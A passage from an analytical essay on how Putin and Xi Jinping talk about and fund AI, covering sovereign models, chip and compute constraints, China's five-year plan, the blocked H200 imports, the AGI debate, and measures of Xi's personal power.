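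His answer was to rely on sovereign foundation models. Prime's *Россия делает ставку на суверенные фундаментальные модели ИИ* (2026) reports him saying that they would add to the country's technological, industrial and scientific potential. He also returned to values, arguing that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing. He therefore asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitize more Russian material for training. Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) adds that he wanted the state and private companies to quickly build data centers together.

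English-speaking readers could easily misunderstand what Putin said about the military. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI can become an even more powerful "weapon" in human hands. The Russian word he used, *orudie*, can mean a weapon or simply a tool, and RT's Russian-language report includes the rest of the sentence, in which he described a tool for creation as well as for doing harm, including in the military sphere. He had made much the same point in 2020, when he compared AI to nuclear energy.

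Two other remarks are harder to reconcile with what Putin said in 2017. He said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, because people and machines also have to work well together. He also warned that the most advanced models are becoming more expensive, that their long-term commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed," and that the banks lending to such projects are taking a risk. He gave this warning at a conference hosted by a bank that had invested heavily in AI, which makes it a little more credible than ordinary praise for the industry. But one would also expect the president of a country that can't afford the most advanced models to say this.

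Putin still talks about leading in AI. In Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026) ("Putin Proposes Updating the National AI Strategy to 2036"), he says Russia must reorganize its management, industry and society around AI to take leading positions. He proposed a new version of the strategy that runs to 2036, along with a national action plan. Putin would also have to leave office in 2036 under the constitution as he amended it in 2020, but Russian planning documents already used 2036 as a horizon in 2024, so the date probably has no personal meaning.

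Putin's position on regulation has hardly changed. At Valdai in 2024, he said that AI is impossible to ban. In 2026, he said that Russia should protect the state, its critical infrastructure and its citizens, but not impose excessive prohibitions or try to block the technology, since that "just cannot be done." He also wanted Russia to decide for itself what safety, quality and behavior to require of its foundation models.

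### What Russia can afford

A bid for AI dominance needs enormous computing power, and Russia has fallen further behind since 2017. In November 2021 the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers ranked Yandex's Chervonenkis 19th. By 2026, Huxiu reported, Russia had no machine in the top hundred. Chervonenkis runs on about 1,600 chips from the American company Nvidia. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had about 200,000 Nvidia chips by 2025, most of them newer and faster.

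Russia can't make such chips at home. Since the export bans of 2022, Russian buyers have had to get them through intermediaries in other countries, at higher prices and without the manufacturer's support. A model can therefore have Russian developers, training data and owners and still run on American hardware. Sovereign models would protect Putin if a foreign company switched off its software, but not if Russia ran short of processors.

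Energy is a more promising area. In Interfax's *Nuclear energy potential to enable expanding AI capacities in Russia* (2025), Putin proposes putting power stations close to data centers and says Russia is probably the only country already producing and using small nuclear plants. Russia does run a floating nuclear plant in the Arctic, and in November 2026 Putin gave instructions to build large and small reactors for AI. But reactors take years to build, and electricity is useful to AI only where there are chips to use it. Data centers are also easy to hit. The Ukrainian drone strikes of October 2026 stopped machines from working without any foreign supplier switching them off.

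Sber and Yandex are real competitors within Russia. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports that at the 2025 conference Sber showed Putin a humanoid robot and assistants based on GigaChat, and Yandex showed him its generative model Alice AI. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) describes a similar tour Sber gave him the year before. These products serve millions of Russian speakers, and a model can be useful in a bank or a ministry without being the best in the world. But nearly everything Putin sees of AI in public comes from companies that depend on his favor.

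Many of the people who could build better systems have left Russia. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone abroad that year, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, though many of them still worked for Russian companies. Putin said in 2026 that Russian AI researchers are among the most cited in the world. That may be true of some individuals, but Tortoise Media's 2024 Global AI Index, which compares countries on talent, research, infrastructure and investment, ranked Russia 31st out of 83.

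Russia's budget shows that AI ranks far below defense among Putin's priorities. For 2026 the government planned to spend about 12.9 trillion rubles on national defense, nearly 30% of all federal spending. That is more than 400 times the budget of its first dedicated AI project, which had roughly 30 billion rubles for the four years from 2021 to 2024. The comparison understates Russia's AI effort, because Sber and Yandex pay for most civilian AI themselves and the defense budget includes an unknown sum for military AI. Even so, Putin put the money into the war in Ukraine. A ruler who believed that AI would decide who rules the world, and who thought he could win, would surely have found more money for AI.

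That war has given him a reason to develop a narrower kind of AI. Drones that can find their targets after losing contact with their operators do not require a frontier model or a huge data center. They fit what he predicted in 2017 about wars between drones, and the Kremlin meeting in April 2026 tied AI directly to defense. Russia could therefore compete hard in battlefield AI even though it has almost no chance of AI dominance.

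### What Putin appears to value

It is hard to tell from this record how much Putin wants to win. He went from talking about ruling the world to doubting whether the newest models are worth their cost. He might no longer think supremacy is worth much, or he might equally well still want it but have concluded that Russia can't get it. In the model, the first is a low value of supremacy and the second is a low chance of winning, but both produce the same modest budget and the same speeches. If Russia's chances suddenly improved, for instance because powerful models became much cheaper to train, a ruler who had only lost hope might start to race, while one who had stopped caring about supremacy would not.

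There is much better evidence that Putin wants to avoid depending on foreign AI. He has returned to the subject since 2019 in front of officials, bankers and foreign guests, and his demands have become more specific. His government also acts on this aim by encouraging companies and ministries to use Russian models, even though they lose some of the benefit of AI when a foreign model is better. Some of that loss is involuntary, since some foreign suppliers would not serve Russia anyway, but Putin wants independence even where he has a choice.

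Putin's motives are partly personal. A Russian who asks a foreign chatbot about the war or about Putin may get an answer that no Russian official would approve. When Putin warns that foreign models shape people's minds, he is describing a threat to his own position as well as what he sees as a threat to the country. Domestic models that give acceptable answers would help keep him in office. He doesn't need to win an AI race to get these models or better surveillance, but both make him less willing to accept a settlement that would open Russia to foreign AI.

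Putin's opposition to an AI monopoly is his oldest theme on the subject and the easiest position for him to take. It may be sincere, since a state with AI dominance could impose its will on Russia whatever he did. But in these speeches he directs the complaint at the West and does not mention that China is also far ahead of Russia. If all monopolies would be equally bad, a Chinese one should worry him too. Perhaps it does, and he keeps quiet because Russia needs Chinese goods and support for its war.

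These preferences allow a settlement only on certain terms. Russia could settle and still have national models, but a guaranteed share of the benefits would appeal to Putin much less if it came through American or Chinese systems that their owners could turn off. In the citizen's calculation, an even chance that the systems would eventually be turned off, leaving her with the loser's 10 instead of 50, would lower the minimum chance of winning at which she should race from 70% to 35%. Russia's real chance is probably far below either figure, so Putin would most likely respond to such an offer by continuing to build weaker models that he controls, rather than by accepting it or bidding for dominance.

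If Russia agreed to limits on AI, other states would want to check that it was keeping to them, which might mean inspecting its data centers or testing its models against shared standards. Putin has said that Russia should set those standards itself, and he suspects foreign software of secretly serving foreign interests. He would probably suspect foreign inspectors of the same thing.

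## What Xi says he wants from AI, and what China pays for

Most of what Xi says about AI reaches the public as summaries in Party language, full of set phrases that mean little to outsiders. He has said nothing about it as memorable as Putin's remark about ruling the world. But China, unlike Russia, can pay for much of what its leader asks for, so we can compare Xi's words with China's spending, chip purchases and instructions to companies.

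### How to read a Party text

Staff in the Party's central offices draft Xi's speeches, and Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes approved summaries with few direct quotations. For five-year plans, the Party's Central Committee adopts recommendations in the autumn, government planners expand them into an outline, and the legislature approves the outline the following March. Xi headed the team that drafted the recommendations for the current plan (2026 to 2030), so the plan probably reflects his priorities even where he didn't choose the words.

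The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, also holds "collective study sessions." According to the translators' notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), these take place about every six weeks, usually after a full meeting. An outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) adds that the choice of subject can show what the leadership considers most important. The members may learn from the lecture, but the published summary is mainly useful to lower officials, who can see what Xi expects of them.

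Those officials then repeat his phrases, partly because doing so is safe. In April 2025 he asked for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds almost the same words in the plan that the legislature approved in March 2026, and Xi used them again in Shanghai that July. Such repetition shows that a policy is still in force, but not that anyone has reconsidered it. New wording is more informative because someone senior usually had to approve it.

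Translations of the April 2025 summary also differ. In CSET's version, Xi wants China to "win superiority" in AI, while in CSIS's he wants it to "gain an advantage." The Chinese word, *youshi*, can mean either, and officials also use it for ordinary commercial strengths. Whether the summary appears to show that Xi wants dominance can therefore depend on the translation.

### The plan of 2017 and the first study session

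China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a three-stage plan for AI in July 2017, six weeks before Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. By then the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and related industries more than 10 trillion.

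This plan aims to make China first in AI by 2030. People often cite it as proof that China intends to dominate AI, but a country can be first in research and industry without being able to impose its will on others. The American government's AI Action Plan states a blunter goal, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance," as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists.

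In July 2026 Xi said the core AI industries were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was using the same categories as the 2017 plan, they had reached its 2030 target early. China's chief economic planner still projects that the wider industry will be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as in the plan.

In 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from American parts. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for," according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its first study session on AI, where Xi described AI as a way for China to gain the initiative in global technological competition and said that AI's core technologies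 had to be firmly in Chinese hands. He also wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

### The study session of April 2025

Xi chaired the second session on AI on 25 April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. He said China's strength in AI had made a "comprehensive and systematic leap," but that the country still had "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. The remark about weaknesses is missing from CSET's translation but appears in the Chinese text that CSIS prints alongside its own translation.

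His remedy was self-reliance. He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to have AI hardware and software under its own control. It was to do this through what he calls the "new whole-nation system." Under the old system, the state put scientists, factories and the army to work on a single goal, such as building the atomic bomb in the 1960s. Companies and markets have a bigger role in the new one. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, the session was the first time the top leadership had explicitly backed AI innovation led by companies, after decades of relying on universities and state institutes.

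Xi also told officials to put applications first. He listed China's advantages as abundant data, a complete range of industries, many places to use AI and a huge market. He did not mention frontier models or a large stock of chips. The advantages he listed would mostly help a country that wants to use AI widely.

Xi said AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for laws and ethical rules in addition to the monitoring and emergency systems. But the summary doesn't mention any specific danger. A demand that AI be "controllable" could mean preventing a system from escaping its operators' control or preventing a chatbot from criticizing the Party.

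Finally, he said AI could be an "international public good" and promised to help poorer countries catch up. To economists, a public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. A model that anyone can download roughly fits this definition, but the chips needed to run it do not.

The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He helped found China's first AI institute there in 1986 and later started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, rather than just process data. If the Politburo adopted his view, it would expect the most important advances to come from robots and vehicles as much as from larger language models.

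### Order at home and standing abroad

At a Politburo session about the internet on 28 November 2025, Xi said that the Party's central leadership must direct how officials govern it, and that platforms and independent content producers should spread "positive energy," a Party term for uplifting and loyal material. CSET's translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), concludes that he still worries about losing control of online discussion but sees AI as more of a help than a threat. That is the translators' interpretation, but it fits Chinese regulation. Since 2023, the rules for generative AI have required services to uphold "core socialist values." People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" mainly means security and control of information, with little attention to weapons of mass destruction or AI escaping human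 control.

Xi talks about AI differently to foreign audiences. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is based. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. The next day Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference, his first in the event's nine-year history. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls.

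He also promised that over five years China would provide 5,000 places on AI training programs and seminars, set up cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. This is inexpensive, since the training comes to a thousand places a year for the entire developing world. Alvin Graylin thinks China intends to use the organization to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. But he expects the organization to do much the same useful work that the UN has proposed.

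### What Xi said in Washington

On 24 September 2026 Xi discussed AI with Trump at the White House. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) quotes at length from the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which is the fullest account of the discussion. Xi said that both countries were strong in AI and had more room to cooperate than to compete. He told Trump that they should learn from each other's strengths and "not guard against each other." He said the two sides could continue their dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. The readout then includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control."

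At the arrival ceremony, Xi had already said that the two countries had both the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In Shanghai in July, he had also called for human control of AI, so the sentence was not a concession to Trump. It also commits him to very little, since it doesn't specify which people should control AI or how anyone would check. A ruler who wanted Chinese AI to dominate the world could sincerely call for human control if he meant control by his own people.

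The readout is also China's account of what Trump said, including that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more closely on it. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Two days before that, he had told the UN that America would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. Xi has repeatedly asked for a global framework. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, which is compatible with either man's position.

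### Which aims require dominance

Xi's statements contain four main aims: economic growth, independence from American chips, control at home, and a high international rank.

China's economy can grow without China dominating AI. A factory or hospital can benefit from a model that is a year behind the best, and China has become rich partly by using technologies that others invented. A settlement that limited only the most advanced systems would slow China's growth very little, and one that also lifted export controls might speed it up. Xi also has a personal interest in growth, because rising living standards help to justify the Party's rule.

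China could also become independent without beating anyone, but a settlement would have to leave it free to build its own chips. A guaranteed supply of American chips would not satisfy Xi because the supplier could cut it off, which is also why Putin dislikes foreign software.

Control at home matters most to Xi personally, and he can have it even if China doesn't lead in AI. Chinese companies already build models that avoid forbidden subjects. He would probably reject a settlement that restricted surveillance or allowed foreigners to object to censorship, but he would have less reason to refuse limits on dangerous experiments.

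International rank is the hardest aim to satisfy because only one country can come first. But Xi may be content with recognition as America's equal, which is how he described China in Washington. Negotiating an agreement as equals with an American president would give him some of that recognition, but an agreement that froze China in second place would take it away.

The five-year plan includes a military aim missing from these speeches. Janes reports that it gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. China could want these weapons to match the United States or to defeat it, and its purchases would look much the same in either case. Whatever its aim, a settlement that ignored military AI would leave each side fearing the other's progress.

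If Xi's published aims are his real ones, most of what he wants from AI has nothing to do with supremacy, so he should need better odds of winning before he races than a ruler who wants dominance would. But a ruler who secretly wanted dominance would publish similar texts, so China's spending is better evidence of Xi's aims.

### Where the money goes

China's largest AI policy, "AI Plus," aims to get AI into as much of the economy as possible. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) gives its target as 90% of the economy by 2030. In the State Council's narrower wording from August 2025, the 90% refers to the adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar products. That is easier to achieve because a company can adopt an AI agent without changing much about how it operates.

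The new plan mentions AI 52 times by Chorzempa's count, up from six in the 2021 plan, though AI Safety in China counts only 30. Readers disagree about the tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds it "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models in one ranking. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader, and Chorzempa notes military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions." Both impressions can be right, because the warlike language mostly concerns core technologies such as chips, while the calmer passages deal with using AI.

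The state spends heavily on chips, but nobody outside the government knows the total. The best-known part is the national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund. It has raised nearly 690 billion yuan (about $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014, including 344 billion yuan in the third, in 2024. Local governments add cheap land and power, and banks lend to technology companies on favorable terms. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Those loans cover every kind of technology, and the firms have to repay them.

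American companies spend far more on computing power. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The American total is also nearly seven times what the Big Fund raised in a decade, but that comparison is less close because the fund invests in chip companies, while the American money goes largely into data centers.

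Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though its data covered only a minority of these systems. Developers at the 2026 Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's best chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, the Atlas 950. This works for training but does less to lower the cost of each answer.

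Chinese planners have responded by trying to waste less computing power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another of DigiChina's contributors, says the new plan continues a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centers, and pushes companies toward shared cloud services. About 28% of China's computing runs that way, by her figures, compared with roughly 60% in America. Pooling scattered machines is more useful for businesses using AI than for training a frontier model, which requires many chips working closely together. But the plan also raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters, so the government has not ruled out bigger training runs.

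### Giving models away

Most of China's leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify them. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and that Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular series.

A ruler who wanted dominance could still let Chinese companies give their best models to his rivals. China is behind, so it gives up less by sharing than the leading country would, and it gains customers and influence. The companies also have their own reasons to share. Graylin and colleagues found that text models earn little money in China and that foreign customers account for a growing share of the labs' revenue. The labs' leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's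 decision to keep some of its models closed as a business choice.

In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. Graylin suggests that the labs might not have known, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the restrictions might be narrower than they sounded. Xi praised open source in Shanghai the same month. He can sincerely support it and still want to keep a few of the most powerful systems in China. Putin's offer to share AI like nuclear technology would similarly leave the most valuable part in Russia.

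### The chips in Hong Kong

China's treatment of Nvidia's H200, an American chip, is a better test because it involves a sacrifice. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than its current products but better than what Chinese factories can make in quantity. After years of restrictions, the US government decided to allow some sales to China. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, could buy up to 75,000 each.

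Few of Nvidia's H200 chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July 2026. In August China's government let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, approving import licenses case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

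Two days later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies probably did want the chips, though. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of H200s sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) puts the number at about 600,000 and adds that the mainland asking price for a server with eight of them had roughly tripled in a year.

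The figure of 600,000 may be too high. At $30,000 each, a plausible wholesale price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would cover only 80,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 would have had to come from earlier sales or other sellers. Even 80,000 would be a substantial addition for companies short of computing power, and 600,000 would be three times the number of Nvidia chips in Colossus in 2025.

Beijing gave up this computing power mainly to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. If Alibaba and Tencent could buy all the H200s they wanted, Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, also describes how China's leaders press AI companies to use domestic hardware. Chinese officials may also fear hidden functions in American chips, or want something to bargain with.

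Such a policy would be odd for a ruler who thought the next two years would decide who controls the world. He would take every good chip he could get and leave building up Huawei for later. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that Xi is sprinting for dominance. If a sprinting ruler would block the imports with 10% probability and any other ruler with 60%, seeing the block should lower the estimate to about 7%. These probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be very different for the policy to be evidence of a sprint.

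Two points weaken this conclusion. First, Chinese companies have been able to use advanced chips in other countries, and Graylin and colleagues report that frontier training still relies largely on these offshore machines, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Keeping H200s off the mainland therefore hurt Chinese AI developers less than it seems. It may have begun to hurt them more in mid-November, when the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to overseas data centers as well. Second, a ruler who expects the contest to last for decades might block imports because he wants to win. Independence from American suppliers is useful to China whether it wants to be left alone or eventually to lead.

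### Does Beijing believe in human-level AI?

Since 2025, specialists have argued over whether China's leaders are racing for AGI or mainly want the whole country to use existing AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic, who disagree about whether China's policymakers, companies and investors are committed to AGI, which could be true of some and not others.

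The skeptics point to official priorities. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, says Beijing sees AI as something to exploit "here and now," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by WMAL (2025), a Washington radio station. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds the same emphasis on practical use in the five-year plan. There is also no public sign that Xi has gathered China's best chips and researchers into a single AGI project comparable to Mao's atomic bomb program.

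By contrast, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is combining AGI research and wide deployment in one state-directed effort, and does not see a choice between them. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who considers AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. After Chinese companies released two powerful models in 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, The Wire China wrote that it is a mistake to assume a government focused on economic growth has no interest in frontier AI. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, thinks that Beijing treats AI differently from every other general-purpose technology.

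Both sides cite a phrase in the new five-year plan about exploring paths toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence," and it doesn't necessarily have the associations that AGI has in America. Qian argues that it can no longer mean just general-purpose AI, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately. AI Safety in China calls this the first use of the term in a major national policy document since the Politburo briefly mentioned it in 2023. But the plan mentions only exploring such paths, and the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the subject takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

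Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled," meaning that its leaders are interested in the idea but have not organized their policy around it. Many American labs expect AI that writes code and does research to build ever better AI, so the first to start this process may pull far ahead. Leading Chinese scientists more often think that human-level intelligence will require robots that learn by acting in the physical world, which is slower but suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Qian also shows that official vocabulary is a poor guide to what Chinese labs do, because they do much the same work as American ones under other names. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, but neither it nor MiniMax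 presented this work as a step toward an intelligence explosion.

The skeptics have the stronger case about Xi himself. His speeches, the AI Plus targets and the blocked chips all suggest that he expects AI to transform the economy over many years and would rather own the factories than have the best model in 2027. The Believer has a better case about the companies. Several of them say openly that they want AGI, and they are not far behind the leading American companies. Xi can benefit from their work without sharing their beliefs, and the state already owns part of DeepSeek.

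Xi's own beliefs could also change quickly. Qian suspects that the shortage of chips has encouraged Chinese researchers to favor theories of AGI in which chips matter less. If so, better domestic chips or a dramatic American breakthrough might persuade them, and then Xi, that speed matters. Letting in the H200s in Hong Kong would be among the quickest ways for him to act on that belief, because the chips already exist and his own government is keeping them out. Tighter controls on exporting Chinese models would be a weaker sign that he had changed his mind, since he might impose them only to protect commercial secrets.

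## How personal Xi's power is

Xi could let the chips in Hong Kong into the mainland whenever he liked, unless someone in Beijing were strong enough to stop him or punish him for it later. In the model, d is the chance that a ruler loses office after a defeat, and it should be lower the more power he has taken from the people around him. Political scientists have tried to measure how much power rulers have taken in this way.

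### Eight questions about a dictator

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built the best-known index of personal rule for their book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). The index is based on eight questions about a leader's relations with his party and armed forces, which coders answer for each year of a dictatorship. *Dynamic dictators* (Sinkkonen 2021) uses the same questions as a guide to China. The answers for Xi in this table are rough and drawn from the events described below.

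| Question | Xi in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does he personally control the security apparatus? | Yes |
| Has he created a paramilitary force loyal to himself? | No |
| Does he decide who sits on the party's executive committee? | Yes |
| Does that committee merely approve his decisions? | Probably |
| Does he personally control appointments to high office? | Yes |
| Did he create a new ruling party? | No |
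| Does he control military promotions? | Yes |
| Does he purge officers? | Yes |

Simply counting the yeses would treat every question as equally informative. Geddes and her colleagues use item response theory instead, a method that examiners use to grade tests with questions of unequal difficulty. It assumes that each leader has some level of personal power, θ, that nobody can see directly. The chance of a yes on a given question is then

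1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the level of power at which a yes becomes more likely than a no, and a is how sharply the question separates strong leaders from weak ones. A computer estimates a and b for all eight questions and θ for every leader, and the researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

A hypothetical example shows why a matters. A question has b = 0, and two leaders have θ values of 1 and −1. If a is 2, the stronger leader has an 88% chance of a yes and the weaker one 12%, so a yes is good evidence of personal power. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a yes is only weak evidence. Two leaders with four yeses each can therefore get different scores if their yeses are on different questions.

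The index has some limitations. A ruler who has purged ten officers gets the same answer as one who has purged a hundred. Coders also have to judge from outside whether a committee that meets in secret agrees with its leader or is afraid of him. And Xi can never get a yes for creating the ruling party, because it is older than he is. But Geddes and her colleagues included that question because a party that existed before its leader usually resists his control better than one he built himself.

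The dataset ends in 2010, two years before Xi took over, so anyone judging him has to apply its questions by hand. Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor did so in a 2018 article on the political science site Good Authority. They concluded that Xi had "not yet crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship" but was moving closer. Personal loyalty to him already decided who reached high office, and he largely controlled appointments to the top Party body and the security apparatus. But he had no armed force of his own comparable to Putin's National Guard, and the officials around him had risen through a party that still valued competence.

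The paramilitary question is the hardest one in the table to decide. Since January 2018 the People's Armed Police, with more than 600,000 members, has answered only to Xi's Central Military Commission, which had previously shared control with the government. But the police are an old state force that would presumably obey Xi's successor too.

V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, has an index of how far a government portrays its leader as extraordinary. In *China’s ‘Historical Resolution’ celebrating Xi Jinping*, Jadeja (2022) reports that China's score was very high under Mao Zedong, fell a long way after him and came close to Mao's level again in 2017. The index measures propaganda more than control. For example, Hua Guofeng, Mao's immediate successor, had his portrait hung beside Mao's all over China, but his colleagues had eased him out of every top post by 1981.

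### How Xi gathered power

Xi launched his anti-corruption campaign in late 2012, within weeks of taking over. By late 2017 the Party had punished almost 1.4 million members, according to *China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk 2018), including more than a hundred generals and admirals and 17 full members of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 that formally elects the Party's leaders. Earlier leaders had also begun with purges. Jiang Zemin, who led the Party from 1989 to 2002, reshuffled more than 300 senior officers with Deng Xiaoping's help. But an unwritten rule had protected former members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, which now has seven members. Xi broke that rule by bringing down Zhou Yongkang, a retired member who had run the security services and is now serving a life sentence. The Party accused Zhou and five other powerful men of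 plotting to seize power.

So many officials had taken bribes that Xi could choose whom to investigate. His anti-corruption campaign could therefore be both a sincere attempt to clean up the Party and a weapon against rivals.

Xi also accumulated posts. *Dictator's Shadow* (Gueorguiev 2018) lists twelve, seven of which his predecessors had also held. The other five were new, including the chairmanship of a National Security Commission that covers both foreign and domestic threats. Xi mostly left his colleagues in charge of their ministries but set up committees above them, which he headed himself.

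In October 2016 the Party named Xi its "core." Deng had given Jiang the same title, but Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, never received it. Party members must now uphold Xi's position as the core, so an official who organizes against him breaks Party discipline, however good his reasons. In October 2017 the Party wrote "Xi Jinping Thought" into its constitution, an honor no leader since Mao had received while in office.

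In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's two-term limit. The more powerful post of Party leader had never had a term limit, as Esarey and Han point out in *The Xi Jinping Effect*, though many foreign commentators treated the vote as the moment when Xi made himself ruler for life. Only custom had made Jiang and Hu step down. Another custom, that members of the Standing Committee retire if they are 68 or older when a congress meets, began in 1997, when Jiang introduced an age limit of 70 to get rid of a rival, Qiao Shi. Jiang exempted himself although he was 71. His allies lowered the limit to 68 in 2002 to remove another popular colleague.

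Xi kept to the retirement-age custom at the 2017 congress, when even his close ally Wang Qishan had to leave the Standing Committee. Two of the committee's members that year had ties to Jiang's Shanghai network and two to Hu's network. At the October 2022 congress, Xi took a third term at 69. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang retired, though both were 67 and young enough to stay. Everyone on the new Standing Committee was an ally of Xi's or had served him loyally, and none was an obvious successor.

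### The purge of the high command

Xi has had a firmer hold on the armed forces than his recent predecessors almost from the start. According to Fewsmith's *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (2021), Hu waited two years to become chairman of the Central Military Commission and could never appoint his own followers as its vice-chairmen in his ten years as Party leader. Xi became chairman on his first day as Party leader. He replaced the old regional commands with five new ones that report to the commission, and in 2017 he cut the commission's membership from eleven to seven.

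Three of the six generals who joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022 had been purged by October 2025. Zhang Youxia, the commission's first-ranking vice-chairman, was the most senior of those left. Zhang had fought in Vietnam, his father had served alongside Xi's in the civil war, and Xi had kept him on at 72, well past the normal retirement age. He was also a "princeling," the child of a revolutionary leader, and Sinkkonen notes that investigators spared princelings during the military purges of Xi's first years.

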